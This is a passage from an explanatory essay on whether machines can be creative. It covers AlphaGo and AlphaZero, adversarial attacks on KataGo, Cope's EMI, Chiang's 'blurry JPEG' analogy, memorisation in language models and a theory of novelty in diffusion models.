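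Researchers can then train a second network to make pictures of goats, by setting it against a detector:

1. The generator produces a picture.
2. The detector classifies it as real or fake.
3. If the detector recognises the fake, the computer adjusts the connections in the generator that did most to give it away.
4. If the fake gets through, the computer adjusts the connections in the detector that did most to cause the mistake.

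Both networks improve, and the generator learns to make convincing images of goats by a rule that nobody gave it and that perhaps nobody will ever know. Langland-Hassan concludes that we need not look outside the system for the source of the novelty.

In one sense the computer still does only what people order, since programmers write the training procedure and the computer carries out every step. But Lovelace wrote that the engine can do whatever we *know how* to order, and nobody knows how to write instructions for drawing a convincing goat pixel by pixel. Programmers know how to order the training instead, so the claim that a machine does only what we order is true of the training steps but not of the ability they produce.

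People still choose the data, the objective (what the training rewards) and the architecture (how the parts of the network connect). If the researchers had collected pictures of sheep, their generator would make pictures of sheep. If they reward it only for fooling the detector, it will get better at that, whether or not its pictures are interesting.

These choices matter a great deal, but they leave much undecided. Developers train large language models on trillions of words. Reading just one trillion at 250 words a minute, without stopping, would take about 7,600 years, so the developers cannot have read most of what they chose. It would be odd to say that everything the model learned from those words came from the developers. Much of it may have come from the people who wrote the words, which raises a separate worry about copying. Some game-playing systems avoid this worry by learning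 through self-play, without human examples.

Parents and schools also choose much of what a child learns and decide what counts as doing well, but we do not say that they originated the novels the child later writes. The comparison is imperfect, because a novelist can reject what the school tried to teach, while a network in ordinary training cannot replace its objective, which determines every adjustment to its weights. Lovelace's objection is therefore still fairly strong as a claim about who sets the aims, but much weaker as a claim about who comes up with the results.

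### Whether causes rule out originality

One could object that training makes no difference, because the weights, the input and any random numbers still determine the output. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Carl Hausman held that a creative product must be so new that nobody could predict it from earlier events or explain it by them, even in principle. If he is right, no ordinary computer program can be creative, however it was made.

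Langland-Hassan replies that, on most scientific accounts, our brain activity also follows deterministic laws and regularities, and that this does not make us less creative. Hausman could answer that creative people must then be exceptions to those laws, but a definition is weak support for such a strong claim.

Maria Kronfeldner answers Hausman more directly, arguing that determinism does not prevent novelty because something predicted can still be new when it appears. A rose is new when it flowers, even if the plant breeder predicted its colour. Hausman's kind of novelty would also require a break in the laws of nature, which we do not assume when we call a recipe creative. Kronfeldner thinks creativity rules out only certain causes, namely copying, which is incompatible with originality, and following a routine, which is incompatible with spontaneity.

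Truly random events such as radioactive decay are a further problem for Hausman. A Geiger counter connected to a typewriter could produce strings that no earlier event fully explains, and they would be no more creative than the typing of monkeys. Hausman can reply that unexplained novelty is necessary for creativity but not sufficient. But if the lack of a cause doesn't make the Geiger counter's strings any more creative, it is hard to see how it would make a painting more creative.

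Kronfeldner's conditions are more useful for judging machines, since we can investigate whether a system copied something. The condition about routine is harder to apply, because every program is a mechanical procedure, which seems to rule out spontaneity. Fernandez also thinks that creativity requires independence from rules, and asks how an algorithm, which consists only of rules, could have that independence. The proposed answer is that creative results are emergent, meaning that they depend on the rules but are distinct from them.

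Whether a machine that follows rules can originate anything may depend on which rules we mean. A computer that solves quadratic equations with the standard formula is following a routine for that task. When a computer trains a network to draw goats, it follows a routine for training, which does not give anyone a routine for drawing goats. Similarly, a poet's brain follows the laws of chemistry, but there is no chemical recipe for writing sonnets that the poet could look up.

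In *Machines That Create*, the philosopher Fazi (2024) argues that computation has an indeterminacy of its own, which she distinguishes from chance, error and unpredictability. She bases this on two results from the 1930s. Kurt Gödel proved that if a set of rules for arithmetic is consistent and a computer could list them, there are statements the rules can neither prove nor disprove. Turing proved that no program can work out, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

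A modern version of Turing's proof starts by assuming that a program, T, can always tell whether a program will stop. We could then write another program, D, which takes the text of any program and uses T to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text. If the answer is yes, D runs forever, and if the answer is no, D stops. Now we give D its own text. It stops if T predicts that it will run forever, and runs forever if T predicts that it will stop. T is wrong either way, so T cannot exist.

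Fazi concludes that all computation produces something new, even when a program does exactly what it was supposed to do, because running it settles something that was indeterminate. This does not seem to follow. Turing proved that no single method can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will stop. But a particular program with a particular input either stops or does not, and in an ordinary computer each step still determines the next. We just lack a general shortcut for finding out what will happen. That supports Turing's case against people who think programmers already know everything their programs will do, but it does not establish the uncaused novelty Hausman wanted.

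A pocket calculator adding two and two also produces Fazi's kind of novelty, so we cannot use it to decide which machines are creative. She might not mind, because she thinks it is more important to ask what creation is than whether computers create as people do. She also criticises calling a machine's results creative only when they look like what a person would make.

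## Learning from its own play: AlphaGo and its successors

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In the second game it slowly built an advantage and gave him no chance to counterattack. Kasparov was so surprised that he accused IBM of cheating. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports that he maintained the charge for nearly twenty years, and it describes the computer's play in that game as creative.

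Deep Blue had worked out very little of this for itself. It examined up to 200 million positions a second and scored them with a formula covering some 8,000 features, such as the safety of the king. IBM's team set most of the formula's weights by hand, with advice from grandmasters. Halina (2021), in *Insightful artificial intelligence*, gives this reliance on expert knowledge as the reason Deep Blue was not a significant technical advance. Its makers were in much the same position as Harold Cohen with AARON, because they supplied the standard for choosing moves even though they could not have found the moves themselves.

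Nobody managed to write a comparable formula for Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid and try to surround more territory than their opponent. Strong players can often see who is ahead without being able to explain how. Go also has far more possible games than chess. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) estimates that a typical chess game has 80 moves, with about 35 options per move, and a typical Go game has 150 moves, with about 250 options per move. That makes roughly 10^123 possible games of chess and 10^360 of Go.

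### How AlphaGo chose its moves

Silver's team at Google DeepMind built AlphaGo by combining neural networks with a search. Its policy network takes a position and gives every legal move a probability. The team first trained this network to predict what a strong human would play, using 30 million positions from an online Go server. It predicted the human's move 57 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for the best earlier programs. The team then copied the network and trained the copy by having it play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. After each game, the copy's weights were adjusted to make the moves it had played more probable if it had won and less probable if it had lost. The trained copy won more than 80 per cent of its games against the original.

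A second network, the value network, estimates who will win from a given position. When the team trained it on complete human games, it memorised the results. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same winner, so the network could do well by recognising the game. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the positions it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. The team then trained it on 30 million self-play positions, each from a different game, and its error on new positions fell to about 0.23, almost the same as its error on the training positions.

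Before each move, AlphaGo used these networks to simulate possible continuations:

1. It followed the moves that currently scored highest until it reached a position it had not yet examined.
2. The policy network gave a probability to each possible next move.
3. AlphaGo estimated the winner in two ways, by asking the value network and by playing the game out to the end with a much faster, cruder move predictor. It averaged the two results.
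4. It added this average to the record of every move that had led to the position.

After many simulations, AlphaGo played the move it had tried most often, because a move with a better average but few trials might have scored well only by chance.

For step 2, the original policy network worked better than the stronger copy trained by self-play. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a variety of promising moves, while self-play trained the copy to concentrate on the single best one. In this respect, AlphaGo depended on human players for its variety as well as its skill.

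The team also supplied the rules, the goal of winning, and facts about each position that they thought would help, such as how many empty points lay next to a group of stones. But they did not tell AlphaGo what a good position looks like.

### The search rule, with an example

In step 1, AlphaGo follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n).

Q is the average result of the simulations that have tried the move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. P is the move's prior, the probability that the policy network gave it. N is the number of simulations from this position so far, n is how many of them tried this move, and c is a constant that the programmers choose. The term after the plus sign is a bonus, which is larger for moves with a high prior and for moves the search has rarely tried. The policy network had learned to predict the moves people play, although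 Halina describes the prior as the probability that a move leads to a win.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a position allows only two moves. The natural move has a prior of 0.999, the odd move has a prior of 0.001, and c is 2. Simulations of the natural move average 0.03, a very slight advantage. Simulations of the odd move would average 0.20, but the program counts a move as 0 until it has tried it.

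| Simulations so far | Trials of natural move | Trials of odd move | Score of natural move | Score of odd move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0.228 | 0.020 |
| 1,599 | 1,599 | 0 | 0.0799 | 0.0800 |
| 1,600 | 1,599 | 1 | 0.080 | 0.240 |
| 4,000 | 1,599 | 2,401 | 0.109 | 0.200 |

The first 1,599 simulations try the natural move. Its bonus shrinks with each trial, while the odd move's bonus slowly grows, and the 1,600th simulation tries the odd move. The result is good, so the search keeps returning to it. If the program stops after 3,000 simulations, it will still play the natural move, but after 4,000 it will play the odd one. If the first trial of the odd move had returned −0.20, the move's score would have dropped to −0.16 and the search would have gone back to the natural move.

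The prior therefore affects how soon the search tries a move, but the results decide whether it continues to try it.

### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo played a five-game match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles, and beat him by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge. Players at that stage normally favour the third line, for territory, or the fourth, for influence over the rest of the board. The move astonished Lee and the commentators, and AlphaGo won the game. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo had calculated the chance of a human playing the move as 1 in 10,000, which is a tenth of the odd move's prior in the example.

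AlphaGo's search always followed the highest score, and the program then played the move it had tried most often, with no random draw at either step. The 1-in-10,000 figure was therefore not the chance that AlphaGo would play the move. A program that picked moves at random according to the policy network's probabilities would have played it about once in 10,000 such positions, and would have played equally improbable blunders just as often.

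Chance did play a part in training, which used random positions and random past opponents, and in the fast playouts in step 3, which drew each move at random from the cruder predictor's probabilities. As in an opinion poll, a different sample of playouts would have given slightly different averages, but a much stronger move would usually have come out ahead. Chance therefore helped AlphaGo estimate how good move 37 was. AlphaGo played the move because of those estimates, whereas a spilled pot of paint produces a picture by accident.

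A tiny prior can also cause the search to overlook a good move. Lee won the fourth game with his 78th move. AlphaGo had also estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play that move, and it had no good reply ready.

### Doing without human games

The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee began by imitating people, so one could still say that it recombined human play and merely calculated better than people do. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that trained without any human games. Langland-Hassan quotes the record producer Rick Rubin, who thinks AlphaGo found a move that nobody had played in thousands of years because it had learned the game from scratch, without lessons from experts. This is wrong about the version that beat Lee but right about AlphaGo Zero.

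AlphaGo Zero has a single network that outputs both move probabilities and an estimate of who will win. The network's weights started at random, so its first games were random too. In each game against itself, the program ran 1,600 simulations before every move. This search usually found better moves than the network alone, so training adjusted the network to match the search results and to predict the eventual winner. Each improvement to the network in turn made the next search better. The program chose its moves in these games at random, with more weight on those the search had tried most, which gave it a variety of positions to learn from.

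After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that had beaten Lee. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat that version 100 games to 0. The team also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network was better than AlphaGo Zero at predicting human moves but worse at winning.

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of professionals' standard corner sequences, and later came to favour variations that nobody had known. It mastered ladders, long zigzag chases that can cross the whole board, only late in training, although human beginners learn about them early. Its successor, AlphaZero, used much the same method to learn Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be recovered from the activity of AlphaZero's network, although it was trained without any human games.

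This is a strong reply to the charge of recombining human work, since AlphaGo Zero had none to recombine. When it found a corner sequence that professionals already knew, it resembled Boden's twelve-year-old who thinks of Shakespeare's comparison without having read *Macbeth*. The sequence was psychologically but not historically novel, whereas the new variations it found were novel in both senses.

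Like every human player, AlphaGo Zero still only recombined legal moves. In its first hours of training, it did so more or less at random and played terribly. Three days later the legal moves were the same, but it had learned which ones were worth considering.

Search still mattered a great deal. A larger version, trained for 40 days, reached a rating of 5,185 on a scale where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. When the team switched off the search and let the network play whichever move it rated most probable, the rating fell to 3,055, slightly below that of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015. The network without search therefore played roughly as well as a strong professional who could think ahead.

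### What people have learned from the machines

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether AlphaZero's network contains ideas that people can use. If its best moves depended only on calculating further than any person can, people could admire them but learn little from them.

AlphaZero's network represents each chess position internally as a long list of numbers. The researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines it had considered and rejected. They looked for simple combinations of the numbers that were consistently higher in the preferred line, and treated each combination as a candidate concept. To test whether a concept could be taught, they trained an early, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, then checked whether that version chose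 better moves in new positions. This test ruled out 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then removed about a quarter of the rest, because AlphaZero's games accounted for them no better than grandmasters' games did.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions, without any explanation in words, and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and in 24 of 51 afterwards. Their results improved on eight of the 13 concepts tested, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

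In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where a pawn could immediately chase it away, then retreated to the square the grandmaster had originally chosen. The apparently wasted move draws the pawn forward, which weakens the shelter around the black king. White can later give up the queen for two lesser pieces and stand better, a sacrifice that would lose without that weakness. The grandmaster called the bishop move "clever". *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, also describes a player who solved a puzzle about valuing space over material before any teaching but missed the same idea afterwards.

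The study acknowledges that it is small and that the puzzles may simply have encouraged the players to look for strange moves. A comparison group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions would have helped to test this, but there was none. Still, world champions probably did not need much encouragement to look for surprising moves. The results make it plausible that AlphaZero had found something more general than a collection of good moves.

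Studies of Go cover many more players but cannot isolate particular ideas. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The players' decisions improved markedly after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more new moves, which may explain part of the improvement. Other things changed in those years too, so the best evidence that the programs caused the improvement comes from a natural experiment described in *Computers and chess masters*. Professionals serving in the South Korean army, who had no access to the programs, did not improve significantly, while their colleagues with access did.

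Some of this was presumably copying, and a player can memorise a machine's opening without understanding it. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes that professionals' moves have matched those of a program like AlphaGo Zero much more often since one became publicly available in 2017.

Go programs have also changed how people play less than one might expect. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) analysed more than 118,000 games from 1600 to 2024 and found only a modest, short-lived disruption in the opening moves. Decisions later in the game, where AlphaGo's most surprising moves occurred, may still have improved. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly the outcomes in different parts of the board depend on one another. Since 2016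 professionals have kept more interdependent conflicts open at once, as the programs do. But the increase began around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo's victory, when Go programs were much weaker. Random play also scores higher than professional play on this measure, so a high score does not by itself indicate skill.

### Composing chess puzzles

The rules of chess do not determine whether a puzzle is good, so a system that composes puzzles needs another standard. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025) attempts to define one. The researchers trained several generative models on puzzles from the website Lichess and had each produce a million positions. They then trained further with reinforcement learning, rewarding positions that were legal and realistic, had one clearly best move, and differed from existing puzzles. They also rewarded counter-intuitive solutions, roughly those in which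 a chess engine recognises the best move only after searching deeply.

These rewards correspond fairly closely to Boden's definition of creative ideas as new, surprising and valuable. Chess experts judged some of the resulting puzzles to be as creative and enjoyable as those by human composers. However, people still did part of the selection, picking the best puzzles for a booklet.

A follow-up, *Conditional Generation of Creative Chess Puzzles with Diffusion Models* (2026), shows how hard it is to substitute such rewards for taste. Before reinforcement learning, only 0.41 per cent of the best model's positions counted as puzzles. The researchers point out that puzzle scores are easy to raise if diversity is allowed to fall, because a model that finds one successful kind of position tends to keep producing it. They reduced this problem by specifying which move had to be the solution, which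 forced the model to build different positions around different solutions.

A human composer could also win easy praise by repeating one trick, but would probably get bored. The model had no incentive to vary its work until the researchers added one.

### Whether search can amount to insight

Halina compares AlphaGo with animals. Psychologists who study animals define insight as "the sudden emergence of a complete solution without trial and error". In one well-known experiment, ravens saw food hanging from a perch on a string too long to raise with a single pull. At least one bird pecked at the string a few times, then suddenly pulled up a length, stood on it, and repeated this without a mistake until it had the food. Researchers usually credit such animals with the ability to simulate actions in the mind before performing them and a general understanding of how things like string behave.

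Halina argues that AlphaGo can simulate. It tries out moves without committing to them and rejects those that turn out badly. Because the bonus in the search rule favours moves it has rarely tried, it can also find moves that were never successful in its training. Halina compares it to what Daniel Dennett calls a Popperian creature, which tests its hypotheses in its head rather than risk testing them in the world.

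Psychologists use "trial and error" to mean trying things in the world, so the term doesn't cover AlphaGo's thousands of simulations. A raven that imagines pulling the string may also imagine a few ways that fail. A bigger difference than the number of simulations is that AlphaGo's imagined board obeys exactly the same rules as the real one, because the programmers supplied them, while the raven has to know from experience, or guess, what string will do.

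AlphaGo lacks the other ability, general understanding, and Halina concludes that it does not have insight as animals do. In Tibetan Go, for example, a player who occupies all four corner points gets extra points. Human players can adapt to this rule within minutes, but AlphaGo could not play the game successfully.

Halina nevertheless credits AlphaGo with transformational creativity, because it changed how people think about Go. Functional fixedness, the tendency to see a thing only in terms of its usual purpose, may be part of the explanation. In a classic experiment, people who had to fix a candle to a wall rarely thought of using a box of tacks as a shelf. Go players learn proverbs such as "the second line is the route to defeat", which help beginners but can make good moves harder to see. AlphaGo came to favour a sequence of repeated moves along the second line.

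It is less clear that AlphaGo transformed a conceptual space of its own. AlphaGo Zero had never learned the proverb, so it had no rule to give up. It explored the possibilities that the rules of Go allow, and the players who studied its games changed how they thought. Halina is right that these programs achieved transformation if the term means changing a community's way of thinking through a creative product. If it means a change in the creator's own thinking, training without human games made AlphaGo Zero more independent but gave it less to transform.

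### One game and a given goal

AlphaGo could only play Go, but that does not rule out creativity within the game. It did mean that AlphaGo lacked an important source of ideas, because it could not borrow from other subjects as a physicist can by comparing an atom to the solar system. How narrow such a program is also depends on its training. The open-source program KataGo, which follows AlphaGo Zero's approach, can play on different board sizes and under several sets of rules because its developer included them in training. It still cannot read about a new variant and start playing it well.

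People also chose the goal and the rules. Silver's team had to tell the program who had won, though not why a good position is good. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, published in August 2026, describes games as still a rare example of machines' strategies shaping human ones. Winning a game is also an unusually clear goal. But Lee Sedol had not chosen Go's rules or goal either. Inventing a game worth playing is a different achievement from playing one well, and nothing in AlphaGo's training would have led it to try inventing one.

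### How to beat a superhuman program

The most awkward evidence comes from programs that learned to beat KataGo. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacking program trained against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo rates its position as safe until it is too late to save the stones. The attack worked even when KataGo ran up to ten million simulations per move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method and used it to defeat several superhuman programs without computer help.

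KataGo's developer then added examples of such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that this made attacks harder but did not remove the weakness. A new attacker won 56 per cent of games against the improved version running 65,536 simulations per move. The researchers say a human could easily handle the shapes crucial to the attack.

This is evidence that KataGo's judgement does not rest on a general grasp of when stones are safe. A person who understood that would not misjudge a group merely because it formed a ring, though this leaves open what understanding requires. More simulations help little because the same mistaken judgement guides which lines the search explores.

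AlphaGo's good moves could still have been creative even if it would have misplayed a ring of stones. Move 37 was strong regardless, just as William Herschel's discovery of Uranus was an achievement even though he believed the Sun was inhabited. But the attacks do show that a long record of success is evidence of ability only in situations like those in the record. KataGo had beaten strong opponents in a huge number of games, but hardly any of them had tried to make it build a ring.

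The attacker's strategy was new, surprised Go experts, and was extremely effective against its intended opponent, so the strategy is creative on the standard definition. Yet the attacker otherwise played Go so badly that human amateurs could beat it.

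## Recombining human work: language and image generators

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which had no human games to recombine, language and image generators learn almost entirely from things people have made. Critics therefore say that these systems only rearrange other people's work. David Cope's music program Experiments in Musical Intelligence (EMI) is a useful comparison because Cope said openly that it did just that.

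Cope, a composer at the University of California, Santa Cruz, began the program in the early 1980s while putting off a piece with a deadline. According to the Computer History Museum's *Algorithmic Music*, he wanted it to suggest music in his own style so that he could reject its suggestions and write something else. The program became better known for imitating dead composers.

In 1991 Cope, in *Recombinant Music*, first showed what happens without any method. He cut passages from two Mozart piano sonatas into single beats and shuffled them, and got what he called "musical gibberish". The bars in a musical dice game fit together because somebody wrote them to be interchangeable, but Mozart did not write his sonatas that way. EMI therefore works in three steps:

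1. It looks for "signatures", short patterns that recur in several works by the same composer, and fixes them in place, usually near the end of a phrase.
2. It labels the other fragments by their function in the harmony, such as settling in the home key or preparing a return to it.
3. It takes the order of functions from one original piece, fills each place with a fragment that has the right function, and shifts the notes so that the joins are smooth.

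To find signatures, EMI has to recognise patterns that are similar but not identical. Cope gives two bars of Mozart that share fewer than half their pitches. The steps between notes in the first bar, in semitones, are 0, −1, +1, +4, −3, +1, and those in the second are 0, −1, +1, +3, −2, +1. The bars match if the program lets each step differ by up to one semitone. If the tolerance is too small, EMI misses real signatures, and if it is too large, EMI accepts patterns that don't identify any composer. EMI chooses at random among fragments with the same function, using Cope's criteria for what counts as the same.

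The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter once ridiculed the idea that a cheap machine could turn out pieces Chopin might have written, calling it a "grotesque and shameful misestimation of the depth of the human spirit". He also speculated that a program would need full human intelligence to compose deep music or become world chess champion, as UC Santa Cruz (1996) recalled when announcing a debate between him and Cope. Deep Blue's victory over the world champion, Garry Kasparov, a year later showed that he was wrong about chess.

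In 1995 Hofstadter came across a mazurka that EMI had composed in the style of Chopin, and he played it several times. In *Sounds Like Bach*, he describes it as new, unmistakably Chopin-like and not "emotionally empty", and says that he was "truly shaken". He had previously thought little of EMI's method, which he sums up as "chop up; reassemble". When he played a real Chopin mazurka and one by EMI at the Eastman School of Music, nearly all the composition and theory teachers mistook EMI's for Chopin's. He feared that Chopin, or music, or the human mind was much shallower than he had believed.

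EMI gives him less reason to fear this than he thought. It needed Chopin's mazurkas before it could compose another, so it does not show that a simple mechanism could have composed the originals. But its music shows that continuing a style requires much less than the experience of a human life, and that expert listeners can hear feeling in music even when nobody felt anything while composing it.

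### The blurry JPEG

*ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, by the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023), compares training a language model to lossy compression, which makes a file smaller by discarding detail and later fills the gaps with something plausible. Chiang illustrates this with a photocopier error. In 2013 workers at a German construction company copied a floor plan with rooms of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, and the copy gave all three as 14.13. To save space, the photocopier stored a single image for regions that looked alike, and it had treated the three labels as the same.

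On this view, a chatbot's false statements are like the photocopier's wrong numbers. It produces clever mixtures, such as a lost sock described in the style of the Declaration of Independence, much as an image program estimates a missing pixel from the pixels on either side. Chiang also says people are impressed because a student who puts something in her own words has usually understood it, and they assume the same of a chatbot, which paraphrases because it cannot quote.

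Chiang himself sees a difficulty with the comparison. The best way to compress a file of a million sums would probably be to work out the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator, which could also do sums that were never in the file. So even if a model is a compressed copy of the web, we don't know whether it has only approximated the text or has found rules that go beyond it. Chiang's evidence for approximation was that GPT-3, a model from 2020, got only about 10 per cent of sums with five-digit numbers right. This was reasonable evidence about GPT-3, but it is weak evidence about later models that have proved theorems nobody had proved before.

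Langland-Hassan replied with evidence from GPT-4, which could suggest plausible reasons why an employee might avoid a task and then boast about it to a colleague. It also did well on university and law school admission tests, which are designed to require more than memorised text. He added that derivative work can be creative. Bob Dylan owed a great deal to Woody Guthrie, as Raymond Carver did to Ernest Hemingway.

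Chiang proposed that his comparison would stop applying once models could produce text good enough to train other models. Developers now regularly train models on generated text, though they usually filter it first, for example by keeping only the solutions that pass a check. Chiang's comparison leaves out this kind of selection. Saving a JPEG repeatedly only makes it worse, but a language model can improve by training on its own attempts if something separates the good ones from the bad, as Yuksekgonul and colleagues showed with the problem about overlapping sets.

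### Copying word for word

Most language models will quote the opening of Hamlet's best-known speech exactly if asked, although Chiang writes that nobody will get an exact quotation out of such a model. Langland-Hassan writes that the model contains no texts saved word for word, and he is right that it has no file of the speech inside it. But training can make one continuation so much more probable than any other that the model reproduces a passage exactly.

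Models also reproduce less famous texts. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of passages of training text from GPT-2, including people's contact details. In 2025 A. Feder Cooper and colleagues reported that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, could reproduce almost all of the first Harry Potter book when prompted with a few words from its opening. However, the models they tested had not memorised most of the books they tried. Models are much more likely to memorise text that appears many times in the training data, so the same model may copy some passages and compose others.

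Researchers can measure how much of a model's ordinary output is new by checking every run of n words, or n-gram, against its training data. R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues did this for GPT-2 and some smaller models. They found that short runs were new less often than in human writing, while overall sentence structure was new at least as often. The models also occasionally copied passages of more than a thousand words. In 2024, by contrast, William Merrill and colleagues tested different models and found that runs of more than four tokens were new less often than in human text, while shorter runs were new more often. Measured novelty therefore depends partly on the model, the sampling method and the length of the run.

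In *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, Ximing Lu and colleagues calculated a "creativity index", which measures how little of a text one could piece together from snippets already on the web, including close paraphrases. Professional writers scored on average 66 per cent higher than language models. Training models to give answers that people prefer lowered the models' scores by about 30 per cent.

These measures of copying are useful, but a string of random words would score very well on all of them. They can also miss what is new about a text, because a mathematician may write a completely original proof in stock phrases. A low score suggests that a model relies heavily on ready-made wording, which is a weakness in poetry but hardly matters in a proof.

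### Why image generators do not just return their training images

The most precise account of how a trained generator makes something new concerns image diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. These models learn by estimating how to remove noise that the computer has added to training images. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) starts from the fact that a network that learned this task perfectly would never produce anything new.

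To see why, suppose the network has a noisy picture and must work out where it came from. The best method is to give each training image a weight that depends on how easily noise could have turned it into this picture. Apart from a scaling factor, the weight is proportional to

e^(−d²/2σ²),

where d is the distance between the two pictures and σ² is the amount of noise (its variance). The computer then moves the picture towards the weighted average of the training images.

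In a simple example, each picture is a single pixel, where −1 is black and +1 is white, and the training set contains one picture of each. The noisy pixel has the value 0.1, slightly closer to white. When σ² is 1, white has a weight of 55 per cent. Even if the pixel stays at 0.1, white's weight rises to 88 per cent when σ² falls to 0.1, and to practically 100 per cent when it falls to 0.01. The pixel also moves towards white as σ² falls, which raises white's weight further. The same happens with whole pictures, so the process always ends at one of the training images.

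Any new picture must therefore come from a network's failure to do what its training rewards. Kamb and Ganguli asked why this failure produces reasonable pictures instead of smears. They studied convolutional networks, which are limited by design to calculating the change to each pixel from a small window around it (locality) and using the same calculation everywhere in the picture (equivariance).

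They then worked out the best possible denoiser under these limits. It uses the same weights as before but compares small patches instead of whole images. Each part of the picture moves towards whichever training patch it resembles most, and parts that are far apart can follow different images. Because of equivariance, a patch from one corner of a training image can end up in the middle of the new one. Equivariance alone would only give shifted copies of the training images, so most of the novelty comes from locality.

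Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. A perfect denoiser could return only those two, but a denoiser with windows of 3 × 3 pixels can stop at any picture in which every pixel matches the colour of most pixels in its window. Vertical stripes at least two pixels wide always meet this condition, as do some other patterns. If the picture is 32 pixels wide and its left and right edges join up, there are 4,870,846 such striped patterns, including the two training images.

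Kamb and Ganguli tested the theory by giving their formula and a trained network the same starting noise and comparing the resulting images pixel by pixel. They measured the match by r², which is 1 for a perfect match. On four sets of small images (digits, clothes, faces, and assorted animals and vehicles), the median r² for the best-matched network was 0.94 to 0.96 according to their summary and 0.90 to 0.96 according to their detailed results. They first had to measure how the size of the window shrinks in the trained networks as the picture takes shape. Apart from that measurement, the formula predicts individual new pictures without any training.

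The theory also explains why the trained networks sometimes drew trousers with three legs, a familiar kind of fault. Late in the process, the window is less than about five pixels wide, so the calculation for one leg does not depend on how many other legs there are. The formula predicted the same three-legged trousers from the same noise.

This supports the critics to a surprising degree, because these generators do make mosaics of patches from their training images. But each patch has to fit with its neighbours, so the result differs from shuffled patches in much the way that EMI's mazurka differs from shuffled Mozart. The generator has no such standard for the picture as a whole.

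Most image generators in use also have attention layers, which let distant parts of a picture affect one another. Kamb and Ganguli's formula predicted the output of one such network less well, with a median r² of 0.77, but still did better than a theory of pure memorisation, at 0.48. The network often seemed to form a recognisable object from the mosaic that the formula predicted. A later physics paper, *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026), builds on the mosaic account, but nobody has yet explained large text-to-image generators as exactly.

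### Settling on a combination first

Combining ideas well often requires planning. In the riddle "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers", the word that connects spies with shoes comes last, but whoever made up the riddle presumably thought of it first. A language model produces text one token at a time, from beginning to end. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether producing text this way makes a model worse at finding new combinations.

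Researchers used artificial tasks because nobody can check a real riddle against everything in a large model's training data. In one task, a network links "parents" to their "children". The model trains on examples that list two children and then the parent they share, and must then produce new examples of the same kind. Its score is the share of its outputs that are correct, absent from the training data and different from one another.

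Random recombination would do very badly here. Suppose there are 100 parents with 50 children each. If you pick two children and a parent at random, the chance that both children belong to that parent is about 1 in 10,000.

The sensible method is to choose a parent and then name two of its children, which requires learning only 5,000 links between parents and children. But in ordinary training, the model has already seen both children when it predicts the parent, so it can identify the parent by looking up what they have in common and is not taught to choose the parent first. It must then learn which child can follow which, about a quarter of a million pairs. Nagarajan and colleagues argue that this is why their conventionally trained models mostly repeated training examples. When they trained a two-billion-weight model to predict several tokens at once, it scored nearly five times as high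 on this task and on a similar one.

They also compared two ways of using chance. The usual way is temperature sampling, with a random draw at every token. Their alternative put a meaningless random string in front of every training example. To generate new examples, they gave the model new random strings and always took the most probable token, so the string was the only source of randomness. The outputs were still varied, and this method did as well as temperature sampling or, in some cases, better.

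They admit that they do not fully understand why meaningless strings should help. They suggest that a model making random choices at every token has to keep many possible combinations open at once, while a model given a random start can settle on one and work it out. This resembles the composer who takes an opening phrase from a throw of the dice and then writes the rest with care. However, the method needs special training, and in two tasks its advantage over temperature sampling depended on a setting that restricts which tokens the model can draw.

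All these tasks are tiny, and Nagarajan and colleagues describe the skills tested as necessary for creativity but far from sufficient. They did not test models that write out their reasoning before answering, as the leading ones now do. Such models can come up with "sneakers" before they start the riddle. It is less clear that reasoning makes their answers more varied, because developers usually design it to improve a single answer.

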